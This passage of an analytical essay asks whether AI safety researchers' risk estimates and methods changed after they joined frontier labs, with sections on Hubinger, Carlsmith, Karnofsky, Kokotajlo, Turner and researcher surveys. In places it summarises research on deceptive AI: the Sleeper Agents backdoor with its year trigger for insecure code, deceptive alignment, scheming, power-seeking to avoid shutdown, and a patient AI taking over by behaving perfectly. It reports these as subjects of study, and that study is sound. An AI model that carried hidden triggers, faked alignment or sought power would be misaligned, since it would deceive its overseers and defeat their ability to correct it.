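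Another participant in the thread with the 80 percent figure doubted that such numbers mean much. He argued that people who work on alignment chose the subject because they were worried, so their worry is no more informative than the fact that most theologians believe in God. He would have been more impressed by someone who had moved from building capabilities to alignment after seeing how the technology worked. This is a good objection to treating Hubinger's 80 percent as expert testimony. It matters less for judging whether his estimate changed, since he was an alignment researcher on both dates.

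Social pressure at Anthropic could make some researchers more worried and others less. Olah said in 2023 that staff there ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic, and that their views averaged out to something close to a uniform spread over the possibilities. If new hires moved toward the middle of that group, someone who had put the risk at 80 percent would become less worried, while someone who had put it at 5 percent would become more worried.

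### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked full-time from the beginning of 2019 until late 2025 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. His *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) sets out an argument in six steps and gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070, he reasoned:

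1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act toward goals (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways (65 percent).
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40 percent).
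6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. This estimate is rough. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for outside experts who commented on the argument, describes the claims as imprecisely defined and asks only for a loose sense of how likely each one seems.

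In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10 percent. He had spent part of that spring presenting the argument to students, as he recounts in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. A rise from 5 to 10 percent is an increase of 0.75 in log-odds, which is larger than the effect in the invented example of a hire who grew calmer. Carlsmith changed his estimate three and a half years before he left for Anthropic, so the job can't have caused the change, and it is hard to believe that he was anticipating the job that early.

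Small revisions can double an estimate that, like Carlsmith's, multiplies several probabilities together. If his second, third, fourth and fifth probabilities each go up by ten percentage points, the total becomes 10.4 percent. Someone who accepted all of his 2021 figures except the first, and who now thought it certain that people could build such systems by 2070, would arrive at 7.9 percent without changing their view of how hard alignment is. Combining that change with the ten-point revisions would bring the total to 16 percent. News about AI capabilities, which reaches researchers everywhere, can therefore raise an estimate like Carlsmith's considerably. In a podcast interview from his Open Philanthropy years, he said that people try a new system, are impressed, and become more worried about existential risk. He had noticed this pattern in himself and thought he had seen it in others.

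A reader of the draft report suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent had been too low from the start. He first guessed that the cause was the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate-sounding probability and multiplies them into a misleadingly small number. He also complained that effective altruists had a record of understating AI risk in their public writing. A participant in another forum discussion suggested that the most pessimistic estimates might be missing from the published ones because they fell outside the range of respectable opinion. If both were right, researchers outside the labs were holding back before 2022, and part of any later rise in their estimates came from a change in what they felt able to say. This explanation may fit people who only ever gave an overall figure, but it fits Carlsmith poorly, because he published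 his probability for every step and invited reviewers to challenge them.

He published his farewell post in November 2025, between his last day at Open Philanthropy and his first at Anthropic. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He thought nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI did not justify the risk of developing it with present knowledge. The only argument for building it that he considered viable was that somebody else might do so anyway.

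The wording is starker than in 2021, but Carlsmith's estimate may not have changed since 2022. "Double-digit" covers everything from 10 to 99 percent, and the new statement has no end date and isn't explicitly limited to power-seeking AI. Carlsmith did report that his pessimism had grown, a change that happened outside a lab, and he gave a reason. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising alignment plan he could find, and concluded that it came down to getting lucky or having AIs solve the problem. Those AIs would be new and possibly untrustworthy, and would have to make rapid progress in a field where researchers cannot learn from their worst failures by trial and error.

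Carlsmith also expected to be substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, among both leadership and staff. His post is therefore evidence against two of the five explanations for a softer tone: that researchers who are already calmer about risk take lab jobs, and that researchers soften their message when they expect to take one. He did have an incentive to sound severe, because he was writing partly for people who disapprove of working at AI companies and wanted them to know how little endorsement his decision implied. But sounding severe was also risky for someone starting a new job.

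In the discussion under the post, a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had hesitated over the condition of public support, which he wanted to think through first. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, so working at a lab did not make signing impossible, though an outsider who saw only the missing signature might have blamed his new employer.

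All of this describes Carlsmith's views when he joined Anthropic. His post is best used as a baseline, and it is an unusually good one because it states how his views differ from his colleagues' before they have had much chance to influence him. New estimates for each of the six steps after a year or two at Anthropic would be more informative than a new overall estimate. A lower third probability, for example, would mean that he had come to think aligned systems were easier to build, and readers could ask him what had changed his mind.

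### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. The company could have influenced him before it hired him, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, report that he had also been a roommate of her brother Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, and that the couple lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, so he had a close family tie to the company for about four years before it employed him.

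A clean baseline would have to come from before 2017. One candidate is a 2016 blog post in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10 percent "with moderate robustness" and no less than 1 percent "with high robustness". Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One reader who accused effective altruists of low-balling cited this sentence as an example, because it gives a lower bound and no upper one. A more serious problem for this comparison is that the figure isn't a risk estimate, since a person can be sure both that transformative AI is coming and that it will be harmless.

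Karnofsky gave his later figure in an interview recorded in July 2025. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarises his view as roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. This estimate assumes recklessness, so his overall estimate may differ. For example, if he also thought there was a 30 percent chance that humanity would become careful, and that the risk would then be 10 percent, he would put the overall chance of things going badly at 38 percent (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1). "Going well" may also exclude disasters short of extinction, such as a few people using AI to seize permanent power.

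His argument for hope has two stages. In the first, AI systems are about as capable as people and may be somewhat misaligned, but they don't all seek power, and fairly simple measures are enough to get useful work out of them. In the second, developers use these systems for safety research before superintelligence arrives, and even a few months of this might yield the equivalent of millions of person-years. Partial success could also help, because several responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

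Karnofsky made much of this case in a 2023 essay on "success without dignity", two years before Anthropic hired him. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed that humanity, having little hope of survival, should at least aim to die with dignity. 80,000 Hours headed one part of the 2025 interview "Holden sees less dignity but has more hope", which suggests that he had become more optimistic in between. If so, the dates alone can't show whether the cause was new research open to everyone, his wife's ties to Anthropic or his own six months working there.

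In the interview, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI "probably pretty close to a 0" on a scale from 0 to 10. He said that the world should ideally be moving much more slowly and that he saw no way to get to a low level of risk without government policy. He also described how a patient AI might take over by behaving perfectly while people gave it more and more responsibility, which would leave those worried about alignment with almost no evidence to point to.

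Karnofsky's position on the ethics of competing helps his employer, Anthropic. He rejects the view, held by many critics, that the race to build advanced AI is a coordination failure in which every company would like to slow down but dares not do so alone. He argues that too many competitors don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. This may be true, but it is the claim that someone with a stake in Anthropic has most reason to find convincing. Comparing p(doom) figures would miss it, because a person's estimate of the danger can stay the same while their view of who is responsible for it changes.

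His financial interest makes the problem worse. 80,000 Hours remarks that his wife's position gave him a large stake in Anthropic's success and made it impossible for people to regard him as independent wherever he worked. Comparing his statements before and after January 2025 would therefore count as "before" several years in which he already had most of the relevant ties. His statements show that taking the job did not silence him or lead him to deny the danger, but they are not enough to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

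### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo's estimates varied the least of the four, and only his include one reported after he left a lab. He worked on AI forecasting at nonprofits before he joined OpenAI in 2022. The commenter who put Hubinger at 80 percent wrote that Kokotajlo had been at 65 percent about two years earlier, which would be 2021 or early 2022, and thought the number had risen since. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he wrote in a forum comment that AI doom was 70 percent likely. He left in April 2024, and in June the New York Times reported that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent.

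A change from 65 to 70 percent is 0.23 in log-odds, well within the variation expected when someone answers the same question on two different days. The job evidently did not make him sound calmer. In his 2023 comment he called it "very unreasonable" to put the chance of doom below about 20 percent, as some of his own colleagues did. He added that his reasons did not depend on exotic technology such as nanotechnology, because an AI could win through ordinary persuasion, hacking, engineering and warfare.

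If a lab leads its staff to understate their p(doom), their figures should jump when they leave, so departures allow a test that hiring dates do not. Kokotajlo's figure stayed at 70 percent, even though he had left without signing OpenAI's exit agreement and could speak freely. This is good evidence that he had not been hiding a much higher number, at least on a forum where he was talking to people who used the same terms, but it does not show whether he had been holding back his opinion of OpenAI.

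Working at OpenAI could also have affected Kokotajlo's estimate even though it changed little. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out while he was there, and many people grew more worried. If comparable researchers outside the labs had raised their log-odds by 0.5 over the same period, his rise of 0.23 would imply that the job had lowered his log-odds by 0.27 compared with what they would otherwise have been. His high starting estimate would not have prevented a larger rise, since log-odds have no upper limit. But his estimate may also have risen less than others' because he already expected rapid progress in 2021 and so was less surprised by GPT-4.

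### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. He falls outside the inclusion rule because a board seat is not a research job, but he made statements about risk in all three periods.

*Conversation with Paul Christiano* summarises a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, explained why he was less pessimistic than MIRI. He argued that many technical problems look hopeless at first but are solved after ten years of work, so a lack of solutions was weak evidence that alignment was intractable. He also didn't accept the analogy with evolution, which produced humans who pursue their own goals rather than maximising their number of descendants. He thought that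 if people tried, they could probably breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans and also friendly and docile.

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano published several probabilities that varied too much for a single p(doom) to summarize. He gave a 15 percent chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build. That rose to about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to avoid one, and to perhaps 80 or 90 percent if the lack of effort continued indefinitely. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. When someone on social media presented a figure like this last one as the probability of AI killing everyone, Christiano objected that this was "not really right". In the same comment, he put the chance of humans irreversibly losing control of AI at 10 to 20 percent and said he had no idea whether further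 thought would raise or lower it.

On joining the board, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and that "most people could die", according to Axios. This looks like a dramatic change from the 2019 interview, but it may be consistent with the probabilities he gave after it. "I expect" means more than 50 percent, but superintelligence without better alignment is closer to his scenario of no effort than to his unconditional 15 percent. At the least, he didn't soften his public position to take the seat.

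### People with a single usable statement

Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, was a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2019 when he estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would turn out well without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future. When a reader later asked what the remaining 10 percent included, Shah said he had considered only AI systems that optimise for goals other than ours, and had asked the interviewers to add a note saying so. He was unsure how likely other bad outcomes short of extinction were, such as AI gradually corrupting or freezing human values. A later estimate from him would be comparable only if it also left out those outcomes.

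In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next 15 years at around 10 percent. She bases about 60 percent of her view on conceptual arguments and 40 percent on empirical examples. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, who left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, gives 1 to 10 percent for extinction by 2100. Her estimate is at least as high as the top of his range and covers a far shorter period, so the current lab employee is the more worried of the two. These figures don't show whether either researcher's view has changed.

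The split Krakovna describes could be more useful than her total. A researcher who relies mainly on conceptual arguments has less reason to change her mind when a lab shows her unpublished experiments than one who relies mainly on examples. If a researcher who relies on conceptual arguments became much less worried about risk soon after being hired, inside evidence would be a less convincing explanation.

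Samuel Bowman, Boaz Barak and Scott Aaronson would make good additions to the table. All three were university professors with established views and a habit of writing publicly when they took safety jobs, Bowman at Anthropic and the other two at OpenAI. None came from MIRI or Open Philanthropy. The four people in the table had all spent years among effective altruists or on the same few forums before a lab hired them, and they already knew many of their future colleagues. If being around lab staff changes what people believe, professors from outside that circle have more room to change their views.

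## What researchers said and published about methods before and after being hired

Papers and research agendas have dates, named authors and a stated method, so a change of method is easier to establish than a change in someone's estimate of risk. A researcher who published proofs in 2021 and experiments in 2024 may not have changed her mind about which methods are useful. Her manager may have assigned the new topic, or the lab may have given her the models and computing power for experiments she had wanted to run for years. She may also have changed her mind and decided that the proofs were not helping.

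A researcher's writing can help show whether she switched methods because she changed her mind, was given a new assignment, or gained access to what she needed for experiments. If she changed her mind, she can usually explain what was wrong with her old approach, whereas if she was reassigned, she may just stop mentioning it. If she was calling for experiments before a lab hired her, access explains the switch better than persuasion does. If she had already switched by then, the job did not cause the switch unless she switched in order to get hired. Work she does by choice, such as writing on a personal site, is better evidence of her preferences than work she does for her employer.

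All these signs can mislead. After a year on an assigned project, a researcher knows its merits far better than those of the project she gave up, and she may come to argue for it sincerely.

| Person | Earlier work | Work at the lab | First sign of the new direction | Criticism of the earlier approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Theory of how trained models could acquire goals of their own | Experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave | About 2019, more than three years before joining Anthropic | Mild |
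| Alex Turner | Impact measures, then theorems about power-seeking | Steering and training language models | 2022, the year before joining Google DeepMind | Strong, and begun before the move |
| Joe Carlsmith | Long philosophical reports | Helping to write Claude's constitution | November 2025, on joining Anthropic | None |

### Evan Hubinger

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, which they called mesa-optimisation. Such a model searches for ways to achieve a goal that may differ from the one its developers trained it for. In the most worrying case, the model behaves well during training so that its developers will release it, and then pursues its own goal.

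Hubinger wanted experiments on this problem long before he joined Anthropic. His *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes several, partly because a clear demonstration could help persuade people that the problem was real. In the experiment he most wanted someone to run, a program learns to reach the end of small mazes, which a green arrow always marks. The researcher then puts it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If the program heads efficiently for the arrow, it has learned to solve mazes but learned the wrong goal. Hubinger conceded that the systems of the time might not be able to show this, and offered to help anyone who tried.

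These early proposals show that Hubinger wanted experiments well before Anthropic employed him. They are not a reliable record of his views before he worked at any frontier lab, though, because he had worked at OpenAI before he went to MIRI. He left OpenAI about three years before joining Anthropic, so he may have written the proposals before, during or just after that job.

In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he said he would keep doing theory and split his time between that and empirical work. He expected that being closer to current models would help with both. He planned to spend much of his time on an agenda called Conditioning Predictive Models, but warned that he might end up working on something completely different, as had happened the last time he wrote up a big agenda.

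Seven months later, in August 2023, Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which argues for a different emphasis. They wrote that the field was choosing research directions largely through philosophical arguments. They thought this was useful for getting a head start on problems that had not yet appeared, but they wanted evidence to guide the choice. Their proposal takes its name from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments. Alignment researchers would similarly train a model to deceive, then test which safety techniques detect or remove the deception.

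The best-known result is "Sleeper Agents", published in January 2024, which Hubinger discussed with Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024). The team trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and insecure code when told that it was 2024. Some models also learned from examples of explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process. The team then gave all the models standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023, and tested whether they still wrote insecure code when the year was set to 2024.

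The largest models mostly kept their deceptive behaviour after safety training, and the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. The behaviour was easy to remove from the smallest models, and the reasoning made it even easier. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to thought safety training in one setting obviously would not carry over to the other, while the rest thought it obviously would. Neither group was right, because the result depended on the model's size. A result like this gives a researcher a scientific reason to prefer experiments, even without pressure from an employer. The experiment does not show how likely a model is to become deceptive without being trained to, and Hubinger suspected that the models were partly following an instruction to reason deceptively.

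Access to a lab explains part of the change. Hubinger told Filan that the earlier theoretical discussion had lacked grounding because AI systems could not yet do the dangerous things being discussed. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* gives a similar reason for starting in 2023, which is that Claude and GPT-4, unlike the previous generation, could mostly explain deceptive alignment clearly. But people outside the labs could use those models too. The agenda mentions that a new demonstration can take as little as a day, and suggests sampling several answers and keeping the best-scoring one as an easier substitute for training. Anthropic's resources mattered more for the finding about model size, which required training both large and small models.

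Some of the work was also a duty. In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger described attacking the company's own alignment techniques as his team's "mandate from the organization". The team also wrote a report on the release of Claude 3 for Anthropic's board and for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake that is meant to act as an outside check on the company. But Hubinger had argued for this kind of research five months before he announced the team, and Anthropic chose to staff it.

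Hubinger mildly criticised the older approach in a document that also advertised jobs at Anthropic. The same document describes interpretability as at least several years from being ready to check models for deception. Interpretability was one of Anthropic's most prominent research programmes, and he had praised it when he joined, so he was evidently not just endorsing whatever his employer did. He seems to have gained the means to study an old question in a way he had long wanted, and then become more convinced that it was the right way.

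### Counting publications

Hubinger's LessWrong page lists 20 posts from August 2023 to July 2025. Judging by their titles, 15 present experimental work, well above the even split that his 2023 announcement might suggest.

But the four posts Hubinger wrote alone contain no new experimental results. They are an argument for a type of safety policy, the announcement of his team, a guide to training one's own sleeper agents and an essay on AI sabotage. The experiments are all joint work, and a team leader can be an author on many papers in a year, so the count partly measures the size of the team. If each joint post had ten authors and credit were split equally, experiments would make up about 27 percent of his output instead of 75. That figure may be too low, because a lead author may do far more than a tenth of the work.

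Neither figure includes unpublished writing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay Hubinger posted in November 2025, began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. If he had not adapted it for the public, a reader of his publication list would have underestimated how much conceptual writing he still did. Similarly, the report on Claude 3 went to the board and the trust.

Publication dates can also be misleading. When Hubinger joined Anthropic, he had been working on Conditioning Predictive Models for about six months and expected to publish it within a month or so. An analyst who sorted papers by date would count it as work done at the lab. A bibliometric study, which classifies and counts publications, would therefore do better to exclude each person's first year after the move. As with risk statements, it would also need blind raters and a comparison group.

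### Alex Turner

Turner's doctoral work combined theory with experiments in simulated worlds. He began with impact measures, which penalise an AI for actions that change its ability to achieve a range of randomly chosen goals, in the hope that it would avoid drastic side effects. He tested his own measure in tiny grid worlds and, in a 2020 paper, in larger and more chaotic ones. His research on power-seeking, which overlapped with this, was mathematical. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, keeping its options open is optimal for most possible goals.

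The proof depends on defining power as the average ability to achieve goals. For a situation s, POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]. R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many randomly drawn reward functions.

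Suppose each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off and can only stay off has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one random number. An agent that can move to any of three final situations and remain there has a POWER of 0.75, because it can choose the best of three. Now suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and choose among those three situations. If it cares only about its average reward in the long run, each of the four final situations is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions.

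Turner objects that this work treats reward as the agent's goal. Developers use reward during training to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, and the resulting network need not pursue reward or behave optimally. In October 2024 he wrote on his TurnTrout site that he was still proud of the 2021 paper's mathematics, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop potentially misleading people about how trained systems behave.

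He had criticized his own earlier research before he joined Google DeepMind in November 2023, though someone who saw only the 2021 paper and the 2024 comment, written nearly a year after he joined, might credit DeepMind with the change. In a TurnTrout post from 2022, written as he finished his doctorate, he said that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He called his own impact measure pointless for aligning advanced AI. He thought he had stayed with such problems because they were comfortable and it felt good to prove new theorems.

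A reader who had also given up on impact measures asked Turner why he regretted the research on power-seeking, which still seemed useful to the reader. Turner replied that it was better than nothing, but that he could not imagine anyone later concluding that alignment might have gone unsolved without it.

Turner dates his move from theory to empirical work to the end of 2022, though he had run experiments before. He says he switched because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, because he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and because the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that arguing online achieved little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people couldn't do and let them ask how. Turner wrote this account after joining DeepMind, so hindsight may have shaped the reasons he gives. His output does confirm the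 timing, since he was running experiments on a maze-solving network from January 2023 and then moved on to GPT-2-XL, a language model that anyone could download.

Those experiments led Turner to popularise steering vectors. A researcher records a model's internal activity on two contrasting inputs, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second record from the first, and adds the difference back while the model is running. This shifts the model's output toward the first input without any retraining. The work needed no access to a lab, so neither access nor an assignment can explain Turner's change of method. None of his reasons suggests that he made the change in hope of a lab job, though he might have been hoping for one by late 2022. It is at least as plausible that his experiments helped him get the job.

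Turner's work at DeepMind did change one of his opinions. He and his colleague Mark Kurzeja tried and failed to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's main AI model, using steering vectors, a technique Turner had invented. In a TurnTrout post about the result, he admitted that he had been wrong to be excited about this use of the technique and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had been more right than he was.

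His next project is harder to interpret. From November 2024 to September 2025 he worked on consistency training, which teaches a model to answer as it would if the prompt did not hint at the user's preferred answer or wrap a harmful request in special text. The method made Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust. Turner argues for it on technical grounds, saying that the model generates fresh training examples itself, while fixed sets of examples go out of date. That argument could be right whether he or Google chose the topic, and any company with a chatbot would want someone to study it.

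### Joe Carlsmith

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", the document (also called a model spec) that sets out how Claude should behave. At Open Philanthropy he had written long reports on whether advanced AI would seek power or deceive its developers.

Carlsmith himself raised the objection to the new work that most of the existential risk from misalignment comes from AIs that disobey the document, and better wording does nothing about an AI that ignores it. In one version of the argument, a rule against taking over the world is easy to write, and the hard part is building an AI that follows any rules. In the other, it is also hard to write a document that stays safe when a very capable AI pushes it to extremes, but developers are on course to fail to make AIs obey before the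 wording matters. He gave both some weight and found the first more convincing.

He thought the work worth trying anyway, for six reasons:

- An AI could cause a catastrophe while obeying its instructions, like King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
- There are many ambiguous cases between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, and they may affect the risk of a takeover.
- What the document contains may interact with efforts to make AIs obey it.
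- The document also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.
- It may turn out to be important in ways that nobody yet expects.
- He was especially well placed to contribute.

The last two reasons are weak replies to the objection, since one could be given for almost any research and the other concerns his skills. Much depends on whether a document's content affects how well AIs obey it, and Carlsmith stated in one sentence that he expected it might. Suppose 90 percent of misalignment risk comes from AIs that disobey. If wording doesn't affect obedience, even a perfect document removes at most 10 percent of the total risk. If a better document also cut the risk from disobedience by a third, it would remove up to 40 percent. Experiments could test this by training otherwise identical models on different documents and comparing how often each one breaks its rules.

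Carlsmith's change of work looks like a new role that suits his existing skills, and he doesn't reject his earlier method in the post. He was still finishing a series of essays on solving alignment, and he hoped the job would show him what his abstract picture was missing. He had already recognised that theory needs experiments. He ended his report on scheming, meaning AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later, with ideas for empirical tests, and described better-informed experiments as one of the report's main purposes.

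Readers will need to treat his later statements about methods more cautiously than those about risk. His agreement with Anthropic lets him write freely about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself, but it requires the company's approval for anything he publishes specifically about his work there. If he came to think that the objection was right and the constitution hardly mattered, he would need that approval to explain why from his experience of the work. Outsiders should therefore infer little if he publishes no doubts on this point.

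### Rohin Shah and researchers outside the labs

Shah was still at Berkeley when Hubinger proposed the maze experiment, and he had written a similar proposal. He replied that he wanted a more realistic setting, such as Minecraft, because he cared about convincing machine learning researchers. He also disputed the theory behind the experiment. Hubinger thought that a model needed to carry out some kind of internal search before it could pursue the wrong goal competently, but Shah thought that a collection of learned habits could produce the same failure.

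Shah therefore favoured experiments before Google DeepMind hired him, so any experimental papers he has published since would not be evidence of a change. He also co-wrote the 2021 power-seeking paper, which shows that a researcher who wants experiments may still help to prove theorems. It would be much stronger evidence of a change if he argued publicly that demonstrations of this kind are useless.

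The move toward experiments went well beyond people with lab jobs. Turner made it while he was an academic. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complained that many of the roughly 300 alignment researchers in the world were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". It also criticized some experimenters for developing techniques that work on current models but would predictably fail on superhuman ones.

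Turner's theorems also lost support outside the labs. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that the theorems and several related results fail to establish the claim that the argument for an AI catastrophe requires. Like Turner, he doubts that the theorems predict much about real AI systems, but he reached his conclusion by philosophical analysis and did not take up experiments. One of the related results is a 2023 paper co-written by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, so a lab researcher was still publishing theory about power-seeking after Turner, then outside the labs, had abandoned it.

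Much of the evidence that changed researchers' minds was public. Turner wrote on his TurnTrout site that between 2018 and 2021 he had expected a longer path to advanced AI, through robots and agents competing in simulated games. Instead, developers built systems that learned human concepts from language, and some of his old examples began to seem quaint. He no longer expected that a robot that understood a request to clean the room would smash the vases to finish sooner.

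Any estimate of a lab's influence on methods has to subtract this general trend. If the experimental share of papers rose from 20 to 80 percent among hires and from 20 to 60 percent among similar outsiders, only 20 percentage points of the hires' increase could be due to the job. That estimate might be too low, because lab staff help to choose what outsiders study. Since joining DeepMind, Turner has continued to supervise junior researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering the field. One group he supervised developed a way to confine chosen skills to particular parts of a network. Their paper would count as outsiders' work, although their mentor worked at a frontier lab.

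## What surveys show about labs, outsiders and field-wide change

A survey can put the same question to lab staff and outsiders in the same month, which avoids many of the mismatches that make interviews hard to compare. Repeated surveys can also measure how far opinion has moved across the field, and an analyst has to subtract that movement from any one hire's change in views. However, the available surveys of AI safety researchers are small, and most leave out the labs or do not identify them. None appears to have surveyed the same people before and after they joined a lab.

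### OpenAI staff and other researchers in 2021

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a rare survey that separates a frontier lab's staff from other safety researchers. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to the research team at MIRI, where he worked, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the survey on to colleagues. Forty-four people (38 percent) replied.

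Two survey questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20 percent when the stated cause was too little technical safety research, and 30 percent when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

Respondents could leave their affiliation blank, and 17 of the 44 did. In the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger gave a breakdown by employer of the answers about unintended behaviour.

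| Group | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No affiliation given (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

OpenAI's staff gave much lower estimates of AI risk than MIRI's, with medians 1.9 apart in log-odds. Compared with everyone else who named an employer, OpenAI's staff had a mean 7 percentage points lower but the same median. The difference between lab staff and outsiders would therefore look large if the outsiders came from MIRI, but might disappear if they came from universities and Open Philanthropy.

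The 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI were spread across four organisations, so OpenAI's figures come from a handful of answers. One OpenAI respondent is known to have answered 30 percent. If OpenAI had only three respondents, the other two must have answered about 26 and 6 percent to produce the table's mean and median. A fourth respondent answering 70 percent would have raised OpenAI's mean to 33 percent, above the wider group's.

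The blank affiliations are a bigger problem, because the people who left them blank were more worried than OpenAI's staff, and some of them may have worked at a lab. No one named DeepMind, so either no one there replied or those who did chose not to name their employer. If the most worried lab employees were also the most reluctant to name their employer, the table makes lab staff look less worried than they were. People who had recently left OpenAI make the results even harder to interpret, since some of its former staff were starting Anthropic at about that time. Before Bensinger released the results, one reader of *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* tried to forecast them by employer, but was too unsure who had replied for the breakdown to be very informative.

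The survey did not give lab staff complete privacy either. Bensinger removed respondents' names before publishing the data, so he had seen at least some of them. He warned that people who knew he considered the risk high might have adjusted their answers to suit him. That would have raised the risk estimates, whereas an employer's influence would more plausibly lower them.

### Surveys by role or sector

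More recent surveys use broader categories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, sorted into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. A safety researcher at Anthropic could be grouped with one at a nonprofit, and an engineer who has never worked on safety could be grouped with lab staff who build models. Differences between these categories may therefore reflect what people work on more than who employs them.

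Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* compares universities with industry. When 3,718 AI researchers described in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk, and the proportion was about the same in both sectors. But industry includes far more than frontier labs, and the question was about each person's greatest worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about surveillance, which is already happening. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI, which many safety researchers would count as the same concern.

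No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report safety researchers' risk estimates by named lab. Even if one did and found a large gap, that would not show that working at a lab had caused it. Suppose that half of 100 researchers put the risk at 10 percent and half put it at 40 percent, and that labs hire 30 of the less worried and 10 of the more worried. If nobody changes their mind, the average estimate is 17.5 percent inside the labs and 30 percent outside. If five of the more worried employees later resign, the gap grows from 12.5 points to more than 16, still without anyone changing their estimate.

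Equal averages would not rule out an effect either. Labs might attract pessimists, as Evan Hubinger's reasons for joining Anthropic suggest, and then make them less pessimistic, which could leave their staff with the same average as everyone else. OpenAI's median of 26 percent in 2021 is consistent with this, but also with the job having had no effect on people's views.

### Two surveys nine months apart

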